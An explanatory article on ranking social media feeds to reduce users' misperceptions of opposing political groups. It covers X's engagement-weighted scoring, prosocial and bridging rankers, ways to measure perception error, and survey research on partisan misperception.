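# Ranking social media feeds for accurate perception of opposing groups instead of engagement

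## How a feed is ranked and the case for a different goal

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open Facebook, X, Reddit or a similar service. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so a program called a ranker selects a few dozen and puts them in order. The ranker is part of a larger recommender system. Every ranker has an objective, which is the quantity its designers built it to maximize or minimize. On most large platforms, that quantity is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

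Instead of ranking feeds for engagement, some researchers want to rank them so that users get a more accurate picture of the people across a political divide: what those people believe, how many of them believe it, and what they think of the user's own side. Most of the research concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, though the idea would apply to any divided society.

### From candidate posts to a sorted list

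X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the documentation released with that code (X, 2026), the system first looks up the user's recent activity and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, which are either recent posts by followed accounts or posts by strangers that a search model matches to the user's history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

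Next comes prediction. A neural network estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it and so on. The documentation lists fifteen such actions, among them some that nobody posting wants to provoke, such as muting, blocking and reporting. A simple formula then turns the predictions into one number per post:

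Score = Σ (wᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Here P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability that the user takes action i on the post, and wᵢ is the weight of that action, which people at the company choose. The symbol Σ means that the products are summed over all the actions. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of a later version of the code, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

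Suppose the formula has only three terms and ranks three posts for one user's feed. (The numbers are made up.) The first post is a friend's note about a new job. The second is an angry post about a foolish remark by a politician from the other party. The third is a long post in which a voter from the other party explains her view of the local school budget.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of reading to the end | Score with weights 0.5, 5 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5, 1 and 1 |
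|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's new job | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Angry post about the other party | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Other party's voter on the school budget | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

With a heavy weight on replies, the angry post ranks first because its reply term alone (5 × 0.12 = 0.60) exceeds the total score of either rival. Moving the weight from replies to reading reverses the order and puts the school budget post first. Only these two weights change, while the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

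Companies do make changes of this kind. In October 2026, Musk said that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X had made its weights public that August, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relayed from TechCrunch. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting a post −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not the counts of likes or reports a post has already collected, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score much. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.023 from a score, roughly what a one-in-twenty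 chance of a like adds.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written about an earlier release, noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently. For example, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" changed from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December.

The sum has no term for what the user comes to believe, though a designer could in principle add one. Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time". *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's report on a workshop the non-profit coalition held in September 2020, explains how a platform can train a model to predict the answers and weight the predictions alongside likes and clicks.

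Beliefs about a group are harder to build into a ranking because they form over many posts. X's model scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch, but a user's picture of Republicans comes from all the posts they see by and about Republicans. Five genuine posts can still mislead together if they all come from the angriest tenth of the party. The workshop discussed a version of this problem in news, where a simple ranker might fill all ten top slots with stories about Trump, each worth reading. It suggested ranking whole feeds instead of single items.

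X already makes some adjustments of this sort after the sum. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a late step trades some score for variety. An accuracy objective would probably have to work at least partly at that stage too.

### Why platforms chose engagement

The earliest recommender systems asked people what they liked. Partnership on AI traces them to the mid-1990s and Usenet, then the main discussion forum of the internet. There, GroupLens let readers rate a post with a single keystroke and predicted their ratings of other posts from those of similar readers. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users already did, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.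 The weighted formula, with its many kinds of behaviour, grew out of this approach.

Platforms use engagement as their main gauge of users' interest largely because it "is easy to measure", as the researcher Ziv Epstein says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). It also suits their business, since users who stay longer see more advertisements. But advertising can't fully explain the practice. Partnership on AI found that engagement is also central to recommendation at subscription services and at public-interest news organisations like the BBC, because a system has no users if nobody engages with it.

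The standard criticism of ranking by engagement is that a click is poor evidence of value. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, give the example of clickbait, which isn't good just because people click on it. A feed could instead drop prediction and show posts in chronological order, but then whoever posts most often gets the most exposure, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) note in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. This is a serious defect if the goal is for users to form an accurate picture of a group, unless the group's most prolific members are typical of it.

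### From "prosocial" feeds to accurate perception

The 2020 workshop brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others to ask what a recommender should aim for instead of engagement. They proposed general approaches, such as better survey measures, paid panels of users and a marketplace of competing feeds. The following year, *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) made political conflict the explicit target.

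That paper and its successors use some terms from social psychology. The out-group is the people on the other side of a divide from the user. For a Republican, it is Democrats. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

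Stray's aim was "conflict transformation", a peacebuilding term for helping opponents to conflict more constructively, rather than eliminating conflict. Stray looked for ways to do this through which content a platform allows, how it ranks that content, and what controls it gives the user. Most concretely, Stray suggested that platforms monitor polarization continuously, with measures like the thermometer, and perhaps eventually add those measures to the ranker's objective. Otherwise, a system built to maximise something else could stir up conflict as a side effect.

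Other proposals soon followed. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) named the approach of favouring posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. *Bridging Systems* expanded this into a research programme against what it calls the "bias toward division", and adopted Stray's view that the substance of political disputes should be left alone. Meanwhile, Stray and Hadfield were working with Meta employees on an experiment that would adjust Facebook's ranking for volunteers in response to their feedback over several months. By 2024 the field had grown enough that a survey, *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), listed depolarization and bridging among the socially useful jobs a recommender might do, along with getting children to read more.

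"Prosocial" became the usual label for these proposals. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X, applies the term very broadly, to posts with "informative, constructive, pro-democracy, or divide-bridging qualities". According to the paper, the various proposals all try to reduce misperceptions between groups and improve relations between them.

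Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents may not make them dislike those opponents less. A man may learn that far fewer of his opponents condone violence than he had supposed, and still dislike them for their views on taxes. Ranking for accurate perception aims only to correct beliefs. It seeks to reduce perception error, the difference between what a user believes about a group and what is true of it. If a Democrat thinks half of all Republicans hold an opinion that a fifth of them actually hold, the error is 30 percentage points.

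Many of these beliefs are meta-perceptions, beliefs about what the out-group thinks, often about one's own side. For example, a woman might assume that neighbours with a rival yard sign look down on her, quite possibly without ever having asked them. Stray and colleagues included one meta-perception in their trial, how much support for political violence people attribute to others.

### The argument in six premises

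The case for such a feed consists of six claims that need quite different kinds of support. A reader can accept some of them without accepting all.

1. People misperceive the out-group. Their beliefs about what its members think and do are wrong by a margin that matters, and the mistakes tend to run in the same direction, toward a group more extreme or more hostile than the real one.
2. Engagement ranking adds to the error. Posts that draw clicks and replies tend to show the out-group at its least typical, and users take what they see for the norm.
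3. A ranker can reduce the error. Some other selection of posts, using material that exists and signals that a platform can compute, would move users' beliefs closer to the truth.
4. Reducing the error is worthwhile, either because it is good to be right about one's fellow citizens or because of what follows from being right.
5. The cost is acceptable. Whatever users lose in enjoyment, and platforms in use and revenue, is a price worth paying.
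6. Someone may legitimately set the goal. Some person or body has the standing to make accuracy about political opponents a purpose of the feed, and to settle what counts as accurate.

The case for ranking feeds for accurate perception does not depend on engagement ranking making misperceptions worse. Stray wrote in 2021 that algorithm-driven social media did not seem to be a primary driver of polarization at the level of whole countries, but still thought it a useful place to intervene. Similarly, a feed might correct mistakes that people picked up from television or from their friends. But if the distortion comes from elsewhere, the platform is being asked to provide a public service rather than to stop distorting its users' view of each other, which makes the questions of cost and authority harder to answer.

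How to judge the experiment also depends on why people value accuracy. If users end up better informed but just as hostile as before, people who value accuracy for its own sake will call the experiment a success, while those who value it as a way to reduce hostility will call it a failure. The latter may also wonder why the ranker should not aim to reduce hostility directly.

When asked who may set a feed's goal, defenders of the proposal reply that somebody always has. DiResta and Kramer write that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place" when they introduce MySky, a feed that Stray and DiResta built for the network Bluesky. More than 60,000 people use MySky daily, and they can set its ranking weights with sliders, including one for engaging posts and one for constructive posts. On ordinary platforms, though, practitioners at the 2020 workshop estimated that only one or two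 percent of their users touch such controls, so whoever picks the default settings decides for nearly everyone.

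## What accurate perception of the other side is, and how to measure it

Before a platform can measure its users' perception error, someone has to decide which beliefs to ask about, whose actual views count as the truth, and how to score the gap between those views and users' guesses. Each choice can make the same user look well informed or badly misinformed.

### Five kinds of belief about an out-group

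A Democrat's picture of Republicans on gun control includes her beliefs about where the average Republican stands, how much Republicans differ among themselves, and the party's make-up, such as how many of its supporters own a gun or live in a city. It also includes norm perceptions, which are beliefs about what people in a group commonly do or find acceptable. She might believe, for instance, that most Republicans see nothing wrong with threatening a politician who votes for stricter gun laws. Finally, she has a meta-perception, which is her view of what Republicans think of Democrats.

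A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) asked American adults for their own position on abortion, border control or guns, on an 11-point scale. Each person then placed 20 tokens on the same scale to represent 20 imagined Democrats, and another 20 to represent Republicans. The mean of each set of tokens gives the perceived average for that party. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean, gives the perceived spread.

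In the study's demographically representative sample of 2,069 people, guesses about the average opponent were too extreme about as often as they were too moderate, and the errors averaged out to less than a tenth of a scale point. But people perceived less than half the real spread in opponents' views. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' views by 1.46 points, and Republicans underestimated that of Democrats' views by 1.59 points. Both made nearly the same mistake about their own party. When Dias and colleagues pooled everyone's tokens, the combined distribution looked fairly realistic, but only because different people had placed their narrow clusters in different spots.

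Psychologists had separated these beliefs long before. In *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) had 94 Black and white first-year students at the University of Colorado judge both groups. For each of 17 traits and opinions, the students estimated what percentage of a group had it. They also marked where the group's average, highest and lowest members fell. The percentages show how stereotypical a group seems, and the distance between highest and lowest shows how varied it seems. Earlier work had found that the two perceptions can be quite unrelated.

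A study's survey questions limit what it can find. If researchers ask only where the "average" Republican stands, they don't learn how much people think Republicans' views vary. If they ask what percentage of Republicans oppose a law, they can't tell mild opponents from fierce ones. Dias and colleagues suspect that some of the exaggeration found in earlier studies is an artefact of asking for a single number.

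### Whose views count as the truth

The reference population is the set of people whose real views count as the truth. In a made-up example, a Democrat believes that 40% of Republicans support a carbon tax. The real figure is 60% among the Republicans she follows, 40% among all Republicans on the platform, and 25% among Republican voters. Her estimate is 20 points too low, exactly right, or 15 points too high, depending on which of these groups is the reference population.

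Voters or party supporters at large seem the right group to measure perceptions against, since the proposal aims to inform people about their fellow citizens. Voters also decide elections, and pollsters know how to sample them. A platform can't get their views from its own logs, so it would need an outside poll. It can observe its own users most easily, but the Republicans who join may differ from those who don't, and those who post may differ from those who only read. The people a user follows are the ones she actually deals with, but she picked them, and usually not for being typical.

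The question and the benchmark have to cover the same people. Judd and colleagues asked about first-year students at one university and picked traits that were stereotypical on that campus, so comparing the answers with national figures would have been a mistake. Studies also differ in whom they count as members of a party. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), an experiment with charts of what partisans really think, left out everyone who identified as neither a Democrat nor a Republican. By contrast, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the registration for the trial of five rankers that Stray and colleagues later reported, counts independents with the party they lean toward when it compares the two sides. A user asked about "Republicans" may also think of senators rather than neighbours, so it would be safer to ask about "100 people who voted Republican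 at the last election".

### Accuracy compared with warmth, agreement and exposure

A feed can show a user more of the out-group without making her perception of it more accurate. She can start to agree with the other party about taxes and still misjudge how many of its supporters hold that view. She can also feel warmer toward them without perceiving them more accurately.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people talked to chatbots that played supporters of the opposing party. On a questionnaire about green consumption, both bots gave more extreme answers than the real partisans they represented. Talking to them still reduced animosity.

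The out-group is sometimes hostile, and an accurate feed would have to show that. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) used a survey of Americans taken before and after the 2020 presidential election, in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other between 18 and 22 out of 100 on average on the feeling thermometer. A user who guesses that the other party rates hers at 50 is therefore wrong by about 30 degrees. A designer who wants accuracy would correct her guess even though she may like her opponents less afterwards, which a designer who wants warmth would not do.

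A small minority that condones violence is harder to handle. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party "the Enemy"?* reports a survey that the research group More in Common ran after the 2024 assassination attempt on Trump. Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans would agree that violence against Democrats was now justified, but the real figure was 13%, so the guess was 34 points too high. A feed that hid every such Republican would also mislead users, who would guess near zero and be about 13 points too low. A score based only on the size of the error would rate the guess near zero as more accurate. But for someone with reason to fear attack, underestimating the danger could be the worse mistake. Designers who agree could penalize underestimates of danger more than overestimates, but that is a moral choice they should state openly.

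The form of the question also matters. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to predict how much a typical member of the other party would support various kinds of political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they guessed too high on every question. But if the typical member's support is close to zero, a user can get the slider right without knowing whether one in a hundred members or one in eight condones violence. The correct answer also depends on the question's wording. More in Common found that nearly all Americans reject violence against supporters of the other party's presidential candidate, which would be hard to guess from the 13%.

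The same mistake occurs in far more violent conflicts, so real enmity between two groups doesn't prove that they see each other accurately. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research among Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The vast majority of both groups opposed violence, but each significantly underestimated the other's opposition.

A ranker that showed only the out-group's most courteous moderates would fail the standard of accuracy if users came to believe that such people were typical, just as a feed full of extremists would. It may still be tempting to call such a feed a success, because users might well become friendlier and report a nicer experience.

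### Scoring the error

The simplest score compares one number with another. If bᵢ is user i's estimate and t is the true value, then:

Signed error = bᵢ − t

Mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |bᵢ − t|

Here n is the number of users, and the vertical bars mean that the sign is dropped. The signed error shows whether a user guessed too high or too low. Its average over many users shows whether they tend to err in the same direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one user guesses 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, their signed errors average to zero, while their mean absolute error is 20.

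In the 2020 survey, Lees and colleagues subtracted each person's guess from the truth, so a positive score means that a person feels more disliked than they are. If real warmth is 20 and someone guesses 5, they score +15. Before the election, 59% of responses underestimated the other side's warmth, but overestimates balanced them out and the overall error was not significant. After the election, 67% were underestimates and the overall error was significant. Guesses had fallen by only about 1 degree, while real warmth had risen by about 3. Most of the extra error came from the rise in real warmth, so anyone who tracks perception error has to keep measuring the out-group as well as the user.

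Researchers often divide an error by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers to compare errors measured on different scales. In the chatbot study, Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green consumption by 1.49 SDs, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' support by only 0.24 SDs. A single figure for "partisan misperception" would have hidden that difference.

Beliefs can also change without becoming more accurate. The registration for the trial of five rankers includes questions about how an average out-party member would answer when asked whether violence and threatening messages are acceptable. The planned analysis standardises the answers and adds them into an index, which falls whenever participants come to think their opponents less violent, even if their original guesses were too low. To measure accuracy, an analyst would also have to compare the guesses with the out-party's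 real answers. This is possible in principle, because the same surveys include questions about participants' own support for violence.

Absolute error can also mislead, because noise in survey answers makes people look more mistaken than they are. Suppose every user knows the truth but moves the slider carelessly, landing 10 points too high or too low at random. The mean signed error is about zero, but the mean absolute error is 10. It is therefore better to report both scores.

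To score the whole picture of a group, including its spread, researchers can use the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the user's beliefs as piles of earth along a scale. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape them into the true piles, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. On a scale with evenly spaced positions it comes to:

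Distance = Σ |Fₖ − Gₖ|

Fₖ is the share of the group that the user places at position k or below, and Gₖ is the true share. In this made-up example, three users describe a party's views on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Error in the average | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Ana | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
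| Ben | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Carla | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | +0.9 | 0.9 |

Ana thinks everyone in the party is a centrist and Ben thinks nobody is, yet both get the party's average position exactly right. Carla gets the average wrong, but her overall picture of the party is closer to the truth than Ben's.

The drawback is that the distance can't be negative, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, shows that two samples from identical populations will nearly always appear to differ, and that the problem is worst with small samples and many dimensions. Feeds are small samples. *Evaluating Policy Effects through Opinion Dynamics and Network Sampling* (2025) models a person's beliefs as the distribution of the few opinions they happen to sample from a network, and uses the same distance to compare that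 distribution with the truth. If a party is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a feed shows ten of its members chosen at random, the feed's split will be off by about 12 percentage points on average, which would be mistaken for distortion in an audit that didn't account for chance.

Hung proposes a permutation test. The analyst pools the two sets of opinions, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into two new sets and computes the distance between them. The results show how large a distance chance alone produces, and only a distance well beyond that is evidence of distortion. The more common method, resampling each set separately to get an error margin, does not remove the bias because the original sets already contain chance differences.

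### Measuring from the network alone

Surveys are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to score a network without asking anyone what they believe. Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, propose a way to do it. Every user has an opinion between −1 and +1. A user's local average is the mean opinion of the people they have links with, and themselves. The Perception Gap Index is the sum, over all users, of the squared difference between the local average and the average of the whole network:

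Index = Σ (local averageᵢ − network average)²

In a network of four people with opinions +1, +1, −1 and −1, the average opinion is 0. If each person is linked only to the one who agrees with them, every local average is +1 or −1, so each person contributes 1 and the index is 4. If one link is added between the pairs, the two people it connects each see two opinions of one kind and one of the other, counting their own. Their local averages become +1/3 and −1/3, and each contributes 1/9. The other two still contribute 1 each, so the index drops to about 2.2. If everyone is linked to everyone else, all the local averages are 0 and so is the index.

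More links don't always help. Suppose the same four people start in pairs, each +1 linked to a −1, so every local average is 0. Adding a link between the two people at +1 raises the index from 0 to about 0.22.

Gehlot and colleagues also calculate the index for a large network split into two equal camps, one at +1 and one at −1. If p is the chance of a link within a camp and q is the chance of a link between camps, each user contributes about ((p − q)/(p + q))². This is 0.64 when links within a camp are nine times as likely as links between camps, and 1 when the camps are completely separate.

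They then ask which k new links would lower the index most, as a platform might when it suggests people to follow. No fast algorithm can solve this in every case, or even guarantee a result within some fixed multiple of the best one, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the network.)

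The proof uses a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else, except for one newcomer who has no links and whose opinion equals the network's average. The platform may give the newcomer k links. Everyone else's local average stays correct whichever links it adds, so the index depends only on whether the opinions of the k chosen people also average out to the network's. Choosing them is a form of the partition problem (splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums), which is known to be hard. Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty. An algorithm guaranteed to come within some multiple of the lowest possible index would have to find a perfect choice whenever one exists, because the lowest index is then 0 and any multiple of 0 is still 0.

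This result is about the worst case. On data from Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and other real networks, the simple method of repeatedly adding whichever link helps most came close to the best possible outcome. The proof is also about adding links rather than choosing posts, so it doesn't show that a ranker's task is hopeless.

The index has a more basic problem as a measure of how accurately users perceive an out-group, because it compares each user's local average with the average of the whole network. Suppose six people hold the opinions +0.9, +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, and the three with negative opinions form a party. The network average is 0 and the party's average is −0.5. If the woman at +0.9 is linked only to the man at −0.9, her local average is 0 and she adds nothing to the index, even though the only opponent she sees is the most extreme one. A better measure would compare the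 average opinion of the out-group members in her feed with the out-group's true average, which would give her an error of −0.4. This measure would be undefined for users who see no opponents, and they may be the ones a designer worries about most.

Even this version would measure what people see rather than what they believe. Someone who follows only her own side may still know her opponents' views well from reading polls, and a user with a perfectly balanced feed may remember only the outrageous posts. The platform would also need to know every user's opinion, including the opinions of users who never post. Network measures could provide an easy early warning, but checking whether beliefs are accurate still requires asking people.

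### How platforms already train rankers on surveys

Platforms already have a lot of experience using survey answers to rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used item-level surveys. These ask about one post or video, as Facebook's "worth your time" question does. User-level surveys ask about a person's general experience or attitudes.

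Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a typical system. Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to two classes and train a small model to predict them, using the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs. The model's score becomes a term in the ranking formula. The model is right about 63% of the videos it identifies as good matches, compared with 48% for the rule of thumb it replaced. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

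*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives TikTok's formula as a weighted sum like X's, with the predicted probabilities of survey answers as extra terms. YouTube also predicts survey answers, and checks its predictions against some real answers kept out of training.

These systems work with very few survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows surveys on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues gave the survey data its own set of parameters in the model so that the much larger volume of data on clicks and viewing times would not outweigh it.

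The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate how likely each user is to respond, and weight each answer by one divided by that probability. If keen users answer 4% of the time and others 1%, an answer from the others counts four times as much. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar correction at Meta, using age, region and past activity, in *Retentive Relevance* (2025), which compared three survey questions that each drew some 59,000 to 76,000 answers. Such methods can correct only for traits that the platform records. If people who loathe the other party skip questions about it, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from other users, the weighting won't make up for their missing answers.

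None of these surveys measures accuracy. A viewer is the best authority on whether she enjoyed a video, but not on what Republicans think. YouTube notes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so for topics such as news it relies on human evaluators who follow written guidelines.

### How perception error could enter the objective

A ranker for accurate perception would need user-level surveys and an outside benchmark. The platform would ask a random sample of users about the out-group, for example how many of 100 Republican voters hold some opinion, and score the answers against a poll of actual Republican voters. It would match each error with a record of the out-group posts that the user had seen in the preceding weeks. From many such pairs it could train a model to predict a user's perception error from their exposure. When the ranker then compared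 possible feeds, it could subtract a penalty:

Score of a feed = predicted engagement − λ × predicted perception error

The number λ (lambda) is how much engagement the platform will give up to reduce a user's error by one point. Suppose feed A has an engagement value of 10 and a predicted error of 30 points, while feed B has 9.5 and 25. Feed B gives up 0.5 of engagement to reduce the error by 5 points, so it ranks higher when λ exceeds 0.1. Instead of this penalty, the platform can use a constraint, where the ranker maximizes engagement among the feeds whose predicted error stays below a limit. With a limit of 27 points, it would choose B no matter how much engagement that lost. A penalty makes it easier to control the loss of engagement, while a constraint makes it easier to control the error.

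The prediction is the least reliable step, because users who see many furious Republicans may have sought them out, already thinking Republicans were furious. In that case, changing the feed might not change the belief. In an election survey by Lees and colleagues, people who posted often about politics were no more or less accurate about the other side's dislike than people who seldom did, but those who posted more after the election than before it became more accurate. A model trained only on differences between users would have missed the second pattern. To learn how exposure affects beliefs, a platform would have to vary some feeds at random and survey those users before and after.

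Perception error is slow to measure because a viewer's picture of a political party may take months to shift, whereas they can rate a video seconds after watching it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. Some platforms also keep a group of users on the old system for six to twelve months, which would suit perception error better. One workshop participant suggested asking about a user's last session, as a compromise between asking about single posts and asking about broad attitudes.

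The answers are also noisy. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers to item-level surveys, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Predicting how wrong a user is about millions of strangers is unlikely to be easier. An average over thousands of users can still be informative when individual predictions are poor. It would therefore make sense to use perception error first to choose between ranking formulas, and only later, if at all, to adjust one person's feed.

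Some users may also game the survey by giving answers that make their own side look good instead of saying what they believe. When Dias and colleagues offered money for accuracy, participants in some cases placed the average partisan at a less extreme position, though the spread of their tokens didn't change. Random sampling offers some protection, because users can't choose to be surveyed the way they can choose to report a post.

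A platform can cheat by trying out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change, as Cunningham and colleagues observe. Optimization can also corrupt the measure unintentionally. If the survey always covers the same five opinions, a ranker could lower the measured error by showing users the poll results for those five, without otherwise changing how they see the out-group. Rotating the questions and keeping some out of the training data would help.

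### How many people a test needs

Changes to ranking usually have small effects on broad attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect on outcomes such as well-being and polarization at less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Beliefs about an out-group might shift more easily, but it would be unwise to plan on it. For an experiment that compares a new ranker with the old one in two equally large groups, the standard formula for the number of people in each is:

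n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group. An effect of 0.1 SD takes a quarter as many, and one of 0.025 SD takes four times as many.

The trial of five rankers was planned to end with at most 12,000 people, with a control group twice as large as each ranker's group. About 1,700 people per ranker and 3,400 controls are enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.08 SD for a single ranker. If people also answer the same questions at the start, and their first and last answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers cuts the required sample by about half. With the sample size unchanged, it lowers the detectable effect to about 0.06 SD.

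These numbers are small for a large platform. Even at Kuaishou's response rate, 12,600 answers would take only about 130 million video views. Outside researchers have to recruit every participant and keep them in the study for months, so they will struggle to detect effects of the size that ranking changes usually produce.

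## How wrong people are about the other side, and what correcting them does

For decades, political scientists have studied what Americans believe about the other party, mostly through surveys that didn't involve social media feeds. They have tested whether people misperceive the other party and whether correcting them helps.

### Errors about where the other side stands

*Perceived Political Polarization* (2015) draws on more than thirty years of survey data from the American National Election Study and shows that people consistently overestimated how far apart Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes were. Those who saw the widest gap were also the most likely to vote, try to persuade others and donate to campaigns.

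Levendusky and Malhotra (2016) used a nationally representative sample to measure how much people exaggerate the gap between the two parties' supporters. On a seven-point scale of political positions, the two groups averaged 3.4 and 4.5, but people placed them at 2.9 and 5.1, according to Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization*. The perceived gap of 2.2 points is twice the real one. People also misjudged their opponents more than their own side.

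Some of the most widely discussed figures come from *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a More in Common survey of 2,100 adults in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans each said whether they agreed with seven statements, and members of the other party guessed what percentage had agreed. Democrats guessed that 52% of Republicans would agree that "properly controlled immigration can be good for America", but 85% did. Republicans guessed that 52% of Democrats thought most police were bad people, but 15% did.

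On average, Democrats' guesses were off by 19 percentage points and Republicans' by 27. The two parties answered questions about different statements, so this gap doesn't show that Republicans are worse judges. Democrats were nearly right on some statements. They guessed that 47% of Republicans would call Donald Trump a flawed person, and 48% did. They also guessed that 44% of Republicans thought people were right to worry about climate change, and the actual figure was 46%.

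### Errors about who belongs to the other party

People also misjudge who their opponents are. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups commonly associated with it. On average, they guessed that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (about 6% were) and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year (about 2% did).

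Ahler and Sood report that people overestimated the shares of the eight groups by 342% on average. About 60% of that figure comes from the question about wealthy Republicans, because people overestimated a true share of 2% by 36 points. The average overestimate across the eight groups was about 20 percentage points. People also overestimated the same groups in their own party, though by less. For seven of the eight groups, those who followed politics most closely overestimated the most.

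Such mistakes could matter because people infer a party's opinions from who belongs to it. Someone who thinks four in ten Republicans are rich may well conclude that Republicans mainly want tax cuts for the rich.

### Errors about what the other side thinks of us

Meta-perceptions, or beliefs about what the other side thinks, also tend to be too negative. In experiments published in 2020, Lees and Cikara found that people expected the other party to react more negatively to their own side's political moves than it did. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* summarises related findings that Democrats and Republicans overestimate how far the other side dehumanizes them (sees them as less than fully human) and how willing it is to use political violence.

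People's beliefs about how much the other party dislikes them are less clearly wrong, as the pre-election answers in the survey by Lees and colleagues showed. The two parties did dislike each other, so there was less room to exaggerate. The errors seem more one-sided for acts that few people support, such as political violence.

### How much of the error is real

Some people may give survey answers they don't believe in order to run down a party they dislike. To check for this, Ahler and Sood ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The survey paid 25 cents, and some participants could earn another five cents for each answer within five points of the truth. Their guesses were just as inflated as everyone else's. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a change of a few points, but party loyalty can hardly explain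 an error of 20 points. Loyalty may have more effect on answers about opponents' positions, since payment made some of those answers less extreme in the study by Dias and colleagues.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem. People who only vaguely know how many Democrats belong to a union tend to hedge, giving a figure between their hunch and the size they would expect of a group in general. For a small group, this raises their estimate. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue that this hedging causes the overestimates.

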